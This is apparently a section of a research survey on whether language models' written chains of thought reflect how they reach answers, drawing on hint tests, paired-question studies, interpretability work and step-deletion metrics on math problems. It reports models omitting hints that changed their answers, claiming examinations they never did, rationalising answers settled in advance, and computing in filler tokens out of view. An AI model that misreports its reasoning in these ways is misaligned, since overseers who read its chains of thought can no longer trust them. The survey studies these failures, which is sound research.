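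In the plasma proof, for example, Gemini found the argument and Claude wrote the Lean code. The certified text therefore can't be a record of how the argument was found, though this doesn't make the proof less valid.

Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps is safer than rewarding answers, because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. Their experiments don't test this, because they never used the rewards to train the model that writes the solutions. Such a reward favours text that people endorse. Uesato and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that written reasoning traces "do not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning process".

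Verification can still reduce how often readers see unfaithful solutions, because a verifier that checks each step should reject invalid ones such as the patched triangle. For example, if 100 solutions have right answers, and 60 are derived as written, 30 are recalled and 10 are patched, removing the patched ones raises the derived share from 60% to 67%. It also removes every unfaithful solution that a careful reader could have caught, since the 30 recalled solutions look exactly like the 60 derived ones.

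## Do written solutions show how the model found the answer?

You can't tell from a solution's text alone whether it reports the model's computation, so researchers look for other evidence. They plant a hint in a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, ask the same question in two opposite ways, or examine the model's activations. With each method, they have found written reasoning that misdescribes or leaves out what produced the answer. How often this happens is much less certain. Measured rates range from under 0.1% to about 75%, largely because the tests count different things, and few of the tests involve mathematics.

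### Planted hints

In a hint test, the experimenters know one cause of the model's answer because they added it to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, using questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. According to *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to the prompt, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer credited to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

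Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) did the same with reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

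In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from the same two benchmarks. Each model answered each question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. One kind of hint attributed the wrong option to a Stanford professor. Others cited the model's own supposed earlier answer, a data tag containing an answer key, the answer an automatic grader expected, or an answer key obtained without permission. The sixth kind moved the wrong option to first place.

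Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the hinted option. This happened in 10,276 runs, about a third of those with a written hint. He ran each version once, so a few of the changes may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought from each of these runs and judged whether it relied on the hint to reach its answer.

By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

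The judge makes a large difference even when the chains are identical. Young also tried a classifier that accepts any chain containing certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sends the rest to a panel of three language models:

| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
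| Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tag with answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's hint is the most acknowledged hint according to phrase matching, but the second least acknowledged according to Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same option on other grounds. Phrase matching counts that as acknowledgment, while Claude Sonnet 4 was told to look for reliance on the hint. By both methods, models often fail to acknowledge hints that changed their answers, but the exact percentages depend too much on the judge to compare across studies.

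Readers who see only the final response learn even less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. The gap could also arise because final responses are short and a multiple-choice answer needs little explanation.

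### Is an omission a false report?

One objection to hint tests is that a chain can omit the hint without containing anything false. Suppose a model is about equally likely to answer B or C, and a professor's opinion shifts it towards C. If the chain gives reasons for C that the model did use, it is incomplete but not inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that every explanation omits something.

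*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations by changing the prompt, makes a similar distinction. Some of the chains it examines contain an incorrect cause for the model's action. Others contain no incorrect cause but leave out so much of the decision that a reader couldn't predict the action from them. According to the paper, researchers don't traditionally classify the second kind as unfaithful.

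The main reply is that the omitted hint changed the answer, so a reader who trusts the chain would wrongly expect the model to choose C without the professor's opinion. This is why Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness. The omission would also count against faithfulness under the definition from Pres and colleagues. Young adds that a model is unfaithful if it follows a hint and then fabricates an unrelated justification. But his test detects only that the model didn't acknowledge the hint, and doesn't show that the reasons in the chain had no influence on the answer.

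Some omissions may be harmless. *Lie to Me* reports a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a model can solve a puzzle without the hint, there is little reason for its explanation to mention a hint that agrees with its solution. Omitting a helpful hint is unfaithful only if the hint influenced the model.

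A 25% acknowledgement rate therefore means that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out a decisive influence, not that three quarters of its reasoning was false. Hint tests also use one known cue and measure one kind of behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* notes, so they can't show how faithful the same models are on questions without hints.

### Illogical steps in competition problems

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions, without adding hints or editing what the models wrote. Among other things, they studied *restoration errors*, in which a model makes a mistake and later corrects it without saying so, as in the patched triangle solution. The version published in 2026 focuses on two other patterns, only one of which involves mathematics.

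That pattern is the *unfaithful illogical shortcut*, a step that makes a guess look like a proof. One problem from the Putnam competition asks for which positive integers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which fails. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. The chain contains no such examination. A real proof needs a short argument about divisibility by 2 and 3, and one failed example can't replace it.

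In the check for n = 1, the model also corrected an error without saying so. It wrote b = 3 and c = 2, but its arithmetic, 2(3) + 3(2) = 12 = 4(3), uses b = 2 and c = 3. With the values it stated, the left side would be 15 and the right side 8.

Arcuschin and colleagues measured how common these shortcuts are by giving six models 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. They kept only the solutions with correct answers and used a language model to find the steps the written argument depended on. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps, and reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

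All three developers' reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary models they were paired with. The overall gap was 17.1 points, or 18.7 with a stronger judge. When the researchers regenerated solutions to problems that had produced a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% normally. Memorised answers can't explain every shortcut, because some appeared on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended.

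These results are clear evidence of invalid steps, but it is harder to establish that the steps are also unfaithful, because a model might reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the same steps as clearly illogical when shown them in a separate conversation. But the models may not have recognised the flaws while writing, since Tsui found that models have a blind spot for errors in their own replies. The false claim to have examined the constraints is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the solution contains no such work.

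### Opposite questions with the same answer

The rates below for the second pattern come from factual comparisons of places, films, books and the like, not from mathematics. Arcuschin and colleagues asked questions in pairs, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, where one answer should be yes and the other no. A model that regularly gives the same answer to both must be justifying at least one answer with a bad argument.

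Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. That is correct, and the reason given in the chain shown in the paper is that the two places are in different hemispheres. The correct answer to the reverse question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time, the reason given in the chain was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

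The researchers collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points;
- the model's answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points;
- the question with lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. The rate was 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens.

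The lowest figure partly reflects questions that the model declined to answer. With the 1,024-token budget, Claude gave at least one response without a yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. The share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly, because the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer it had previously declined to give. The researchers estimate that around 2% of the dataset remains ambiguous after filtering. That is higher than the rate of unfaithful pairs for the most consistent models, so small differences among them may not be meaningful.

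The contradictions might also arise because the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons honestly from those facts. In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs across eight models, the facts were inconsistent, such as different release dates for the same film, but the argument didn't change. But in a median of 18%, only the argument changed, which differences in recall can't explain. Probes also showed that the model's activations partly encoded the leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

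These results make it likely that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then justify it. Arcuschin and colleagues call this *implicit post-hoc rationalisation* and describe their evidence for it as preliminary.

Passing the test is weaker evidence about faithfulness than failing it. A model that had memorised the latitudes of both places would answer both questions correctly, whatever reasons it gave. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They recommend using chains of thought to spot unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones.

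### How Claude added 36 and 59

In a 2025 summary of its research into Claude's internal workings, Anthropic asked whether Claude's step-by-step explanations show the steps it took, or whether it is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to answer 36 + 59 in one word. The researchers built an *attribution graph*, a map of how the model's features influence one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers can associate with a concept, such as a number that ends in 9.

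The graph showed two parallel paths. One worked with rough sizes, combining a number near 36 and a number near 60 into a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. A 6 and a 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activated features for a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the graph showed a different one. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do addition through a separate process that needn't produce the same method.

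The example shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but it doesn't test a chain of thought, because Claude gave the explanation after the answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it might have used those steps.

There is better evidence that this model uses the last-digit mechanism across different contexts. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where Claude predicted a year from a volume number. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

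Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers on circles, much as one might find the month six months after August by looking across a calendar wheel. This method also differs from the one taught in school, but the finding doesn't show how Llama explains its sums.

The Anthropic researchers also traced a few written chains, including one that followed a hint. Claude had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The prompt included a suggested final answer of 4. According to the graph, the model worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a different chain that reached the new answer.

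In a comparison problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its text implied, and changing the suggested answer didn't alter the result.

The cosine example answers the objection about omissions, at least for one chain, because the model presented a number derived from the hint as the result of a calculation. But the researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they might find before they looked. The example shows that models can do this, but not how often they do.

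### Swapping activations on word problems

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, used a different internal test on problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem twice, once with three worked solutions in the prompt and once with the question alone. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that separates activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time, extracted features from both runs. The researchers then copied some of the features from the first run into the second, a technique called *activation patching*, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

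Δ log P = log P(answer, after patching) − log P(answer, before patching)

A positive value means that the copied features made the correct answer more likely. The values were mostly positive in Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-70M, which is 40 times smaller, patching did not reliably help and often made the correct answer less likely. Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models.

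The experiment shows that worked examples in the prompt alter the larger model's activations in a way that helps it answer. It doesn't support a conclusion as strong as that one, because testing faithfulness would also require comparing those activations with the steps the model writes. The researchers patched only the final token of the input, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't trace causes through the reasoning process.

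It is also unclear which features matter. Randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most between the two runs. The researchers interpret this as a sign that useful information is spread widely. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not apply to models that can solve these problems reliably.

### Intermediate results that never reach the page

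*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, studies much stronger models. Its researchers looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's later output. If h is the vector of activations at some layer and h′ is the vector at the final layer, at the same or a later position in the text, the lens for that layer is the average

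J = E[∂h′ / ∂h]

over 1,000 passages of text. Applying J to the activations at any point gives a ranked list of the words that those activations would, on average, lead the model to write.

The researchers used this tool to follow some arithmetic as it happened. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing any steps. At the last position in the prompt, 21 reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the network's layers, 42 followed slightly later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these layers were important for the corresponding steps. In this example, a written solution that listed 21, 42 and 49 would match the order of the computation, unlike Claude's account of 36 + 59.

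As with the recalled triangle solution, though, the match alone wouldn't show that the model used those lines. A model can even write text unrelated to a calculation it is doing at the same time. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" partway through the word "crookedly".

The researchers also changed these representations to check that the models use them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

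The method has limits that matter for mathematics. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and replacements worked poorly for number words, either because models handle small numbers elsewhere or because the lens represents them badly. The representations it finds account for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic notes that they play no part in most of what a model does, such as writing grammatically or recalling simple facts.

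This division might explain the mistaken account of 36 + 59. If adding two-digit numbers is an automatic process outside these representations, the model may have no access to its own method and could only repeat the standard explanation. Anthropic's line-counting experiment is consistent with this. When Claude broke lines at a consistent width, it used the character count, but no count appeared in the lens. A count did appear when the researchers asked for it. But nobody has applied the lens to the 36 + 59 explanation, and the two studies used different models.

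Tools that inspect a model's internals also don't yet offer a general way to check its written reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* tested several on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and found no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

One result in the July 2026 work favours written steps. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these representations in Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on GSM8K fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They interpret this as the model using the written text to store intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold internally. The experiment covers one model and fairly easy problems, and it compares writing steps with writing none, so it doesn't show which steps the answer depends on.

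## Does the answer depend on the written steps, including the self-checks?

On math problems, a model's answer often depends on its chain of thought as a whole, but not on every step. When researchers altered or deleted single steps, including self-checks, the answer often stayed the same. The model seems not to use many of these steps, though it probably used some that it didn't need. The answer tends to depend more on the written steps when the problem is hard for the model.

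### Cutting the chain short and planting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of reasoning off after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all four, the last three didn't change it. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the tested model continued from there.

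In one question, 30% of a population own at least one TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The model's original chain multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%, which is correct. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model had followed the altered chain instead.

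The answer did not always depend on the written steps. The two scores in this table run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or planted a mistake.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
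| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Answers depended most on the written steps on AQuA, the only set made up entirely of mathematics. Removing the whole chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. Answers can depend on the chain even when it doesn't improve accuracy, as on LogiQA, where the chain changed many answers without making more of them right.

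An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If an experimenter cuts the triangle solution after "c = 13 cm", a model can add 5, 12 and 13 without writing the sum and give the same answer as before, even though it relied on the 13. More generally, Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text.

### Could dots do the same work?

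A chain of thought also gives a model more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. If only the extra computation mattered, meaningless text of the same length would help just as much. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with strings of dots and found no gain in accuracy on any of their tasks. They also had a model reword the chains to test whether the choice of words carried a hidden code, and found no sign of one, since accuracy hardly changed.

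The result for dots doesn't hold for all models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the last three give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On longer and more complex lists, the network failed when it had to answer immediately but reached 100% accuracy when it could write a row of dots first.

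The dots help because each one gives the network another place to compute. At one dot it can add 10 and 73 to get 83, and at another it can add a different pair. The next layer checks whether a third string completes each pair, and the final position collects the results. The sums don't depend on each other, so the network can compute them all in parallel.

The network had difficulty learning to use the dots. It needed training examples that wrote out the parallel sums, and it did not learn from chains in which later steps built on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

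Some newer models answer more accurately when there is filler between the question and the answer, even without being trained to use it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short systems of equations. A typical problem has two unknowns named "ab" and "da", gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The intermediate results are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. When the models had to answer without writing any steps, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

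The researchers then decoded the activations at the filler positions and found the intermediate results there. To test whether the model used them, they copied the activations from one problem's filler positions into another problem that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The answer changed in 35% of cases and became the first problem's answer in 6%. Most of the other changes only disrupted the original answer. The effect on the ranking of possible answers was clearer, as the first problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th.

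So a model can carry out several steps of arithmetic even when the text is unrelated to them. But in the same study, when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate result appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it. We would expect this if the model computes the steps as it writes them. With dots, the results were spread across the filler instead.

Researchers also use filler to test faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. It uses one set of dots because earlier work found repeated filler less reliable. The results for DeepSeek V3 suggest that this is because a long row of dots can itself help the model reach the answer. Even with a single set, the test measures only whether the answer causally depends on the chain.

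### A score for every step

Tests on whole reasoning chains don't show which steps matter. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a *True-Thinking Score* for single steps. The 2026 revision covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

To score a step, they cut the chain immediately after it and add the words "The final result is". They then read off the probability that the model gives to its own original answer, whether or not that answer is right. Next they change the numbers in the step by a random amount of up to 3 and measure the probability again. (If the step has no numbers, they delete it.) The difference between the two probabilities is the step's effect. They measure it once with the earlier steps intact, which gives E₁, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well, which gives E₀. The score is

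TTS = ½(|E₁| + |E₀|)

E₁ shows whether the step is necessary for the answer when the earlier steps are intact. E₀ shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps no longer support that answer. The score ignores the sign of each effect, so a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps.

Suppose the step is "So c = √169 = 13 cm" in the triangle problem. With the earlier lines intact, a wrong number in this step might lower the probability of the answer 30 by only 0.01, because the model can take the root of 169 again. With the earlier lines altered, the written 13 might raise the probability by 0.20, because it is the only good clue left. The score is then (0.01 + 0.20)/2 = 0.105. A later line repeating that 13 is the root of 169 might have effects of 0 and 0.002, for a score of 0.001.

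Zhao and colleagues treat steps with scores of up to 0.005 as decorative, so the first line would count as used and the second as decorative. The first line also shows why they measure two effects. A test that altered only this step would have measured an effect of 0.01 and missed most of the step's influence.

On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored at or below the cut-off. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the lowest share of the eight models compared. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations and were mixed in with high-scoring steps. On AIME problems, the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

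These percentages probably overstate how much of the text is decorative, because the model has to answer immediately after the step. Early in a hard problem, it may be unable to do so even if the step is correct. If the probability of the final answer is 0.002 after the correct step and 0.001 after an altered one, the measured effect is only 0.001, even if the whole solution depends on that step. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. Later steps may matter more, but they would also score higher because the model has less left to work out.

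Their pruning experiment has a similar ambiguity. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron3-Super-120B the rest of the chain, it kept most of its accuracy on MATH, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. This confirms that the score identifies steps the model can do without when it has the rest of the chain. But the remaining steps may contain results that the model first obtained in the deleted ones.

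A training experiment avoids this problem, because the trained model has to write its own shorter chains. After fine-tuning on 300 pruned solutions, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH, while its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is two thirds of 732, so the reduction is one third. At least a third of the original text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answers right. The experiment doesn't show whether the untrained model used that text.

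The model's activations provide some evidence that it treats high- and low-scoring steps differently. Zhao and colleagues computed a *steering direction* by subtracting the average activations for steps with a score of 0 from the average for steps with scores of at least 0.9. They then took MATH problems that a distilled Qwen model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and added the direction to that step's activations. This turned 49.8% of the right answers into wrong ones, as if the model had now followed the false numbers. A random direction of the same size did this in only 2.0% of cases.

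Subtracting the direction should make a model ignore a step that had misled it. This corrected 69.2% of the Qwen model's wrong answers, but subtracting a random direction also corrected 30.2%. For a distilled Llama model, the two figures were close, at 54.2% and 47.9%. There is therefore better evidence that steering can make a model use a step than that it can make a model ignore one, and this evidence comes from small models.

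### Deleting one sentence at a time

Reading a model's probabilities requires access that companies don't always provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a simpler test that works on closed models. They delete one sentence from the chain, show the model the problem with the remaining sentences, and see whether the answer changes. The share of deletions that change the answer is the model's *step necessity*. They also show the model one sentence at a time. The share of sentences that are enough to recover the answer by themselves is its *step sufficiency*.

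They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. On GSM8K the results differ enormously:

| Model | Step necessity | Step sufficiency | How Basu and Chakraborty classify the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | General-purpose |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | General-purpose |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | General-purpose |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 15.7% | 83.1% | Writes thinking tokens, no reinforcement learning |
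| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% | Writes thinking tokens, no reinforcement learning |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | Trained by reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 11.1% | Writes thinking tokens, no reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% | Trained by reinforcement learning |

The most striking case is Kimi-K2.5, which scored 96% with a chain of thought and 2% when told to give only the answer. Yet deleting a sentence from the chain almost never mattered. Basu and Chakraborty call this *scaffolding*, meaning that the model needs to write steps but no particular step is important.

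The 94-point gain is probably much too large. With the same kind of answer-only prompt, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% to 3% on deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the model's replies didn't contain an answer that the scoring program could read, although Basu and Chakraborty tried three versions of the prompt and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. When Brauer and colleagues suppressed Kimi-K2.5's written reasoning in a different way, it still solved 31% of their systems of equations with no filler.

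The other end of the table has a similar problem. On the film reviews, o4-mini recovered its answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time, although the prompt also included the review. Unreadable replies are again a likelier explanation than the model reversing its verdict almost every time. Such replies would also count as changed answers in the deletion test, so if they occurred on GSM8K too, the high necessity figures there are unreliable.

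Necessity can also be low for the innocent reason that the chain contains the same information twice. In the triangle solution, deleting "c = 13 cm" still leaves "5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm". The procedure apparently leaves in the sentence that states the answer, so a model can copy the answer whichever earlier step is missing. A model can also work out a missing step again from the problem, as Claude Opus's results on artificial problems with three or four chained operations suggest. The mathematics required every operation, but deleting a step changed the answer only 7% of the time.

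Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the redundancy objection and try to refute it with a calculation. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, one deletion can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can't exceed 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on the film reviews, which by their reasoning would require at least 1,000 routes, an absurd number.

The calculation reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% is compatible with as few as two routes and as many as 1,000. If there are two complete routes, deleting any one step leaves the other route intact, so necessity is zero. The objection therefore stands. To answer it, an experimenter would have to alter every copy of a result at once, as Zhao and colleagues partly do when they alter the earlier steps.

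The paper's main conclusion, that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their steps, relies on the classification in the table's last column, which is doubtful in several places. The two DeepSeek-R1 models are smaller, distilled versions, and Zhao and colleagues describe models of this kind as fine-tuned on samples from R1. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed its training method, and they classified the model by its behaviour, which makes the argument circular. Brauer and colleagues describe Kimi-K2.5 as trained for reasoning, but the table lists it as general-purpose. Nemotron-Ultra has one of the highest necessities, although it supposedly lacks the training that is meant to explain them. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be a much better test.

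Basu and Chakraborty found that a metacognitive prompt had little effect on step necessity when they tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 film reviews. The prompt asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote an average of 17.6 steps, compared with 12.3 with the standard prompt, but step necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1%.

The first test shows that a model can write a justification for every step without depending on the steps any more than before. Their conclusion that prompting cannot make reasoning faithful is too strong for a test of one model on one task that isn't mathematics, especially as another prompt had a larger effect. When they asked the model for the key signs of sentiment one by one, necessity rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, though accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

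### Are the self-checks decorative?

Most self-checks confirm an answer the model has already given. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the corners of a square with 10-inch sides are cut off to leave an octagon with equal sides. The model finds that each side is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", recalculates the value more accurately as 4.1421356, and rounds it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005.

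The low scores are weak evidence that the check was fake. The recalculation agreed with the first result, so a real check would also have left the answer unchanged. Even if the experimenters change a number in the check, a model given both the first result and the altered check could reasonably use the first result.

In another example, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the numbers in the check, such as changing a 1 to a 4, moved the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. A reader who relied on the check would probably hesitate at least a little on seeing such an error.

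The clearest evidence comes from altering the solution and leaving the check correct. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps contained planted errors and the model still gave the wrong answer immediately after a correct self-check. When the researchers added their steering direction to the check, the model corrected up to about 51% of these answers. But they chose only cases in which the check hadn't led to a correct answer, so the experiment shows that models can ignore their own checks but doesn't measure how often this happens.

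The requirement to answer immediately also matters here, because a model may need to write more to resolve a conflict between its solution and its check. When Silver and colleagues introduced errors into reasoning chains and let the models continue, the models often corrected the errors.

Probes can also be used to study self-checks, without editing the chain of thought. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from the models' activations, and applied the probes throughout the chain of thought. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and GPQA, not from mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked the steps in which the reasoning model backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation.

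In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. These responses contained 2.0 such turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues interpret this as a sign that turning points reflect real uncertainty.

The difference supports the paper's conclusion, but the abstract overstates it by saying that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. When the answer had apparently been settled throughout, about one step in 50 was still a turning point, and the rate in less confident responses was only just over twice that. Some of the turning points in settled responses may be reasonable precautions, since a check can catch a rare error in an answer that is usually right. Others are harder to defend. For example, when asked about the term "New World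 Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the same option stayed above 90%.

If self-checks change the model's answer, turning points should occur near shifts in the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points within ten steps of a turning point and found no consistent pattern. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA. In GPT-OSS-120B, the turning points seemed to come before the shifts. The results changed substantially with the window size and the threshold for a shift.

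Individual cases can be clearer. In one, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, the model's written reasoning addressed the difference between the versions. The written answer and the probe's prediction from the activations both changed, as we would expect if the self-check affected the answer.

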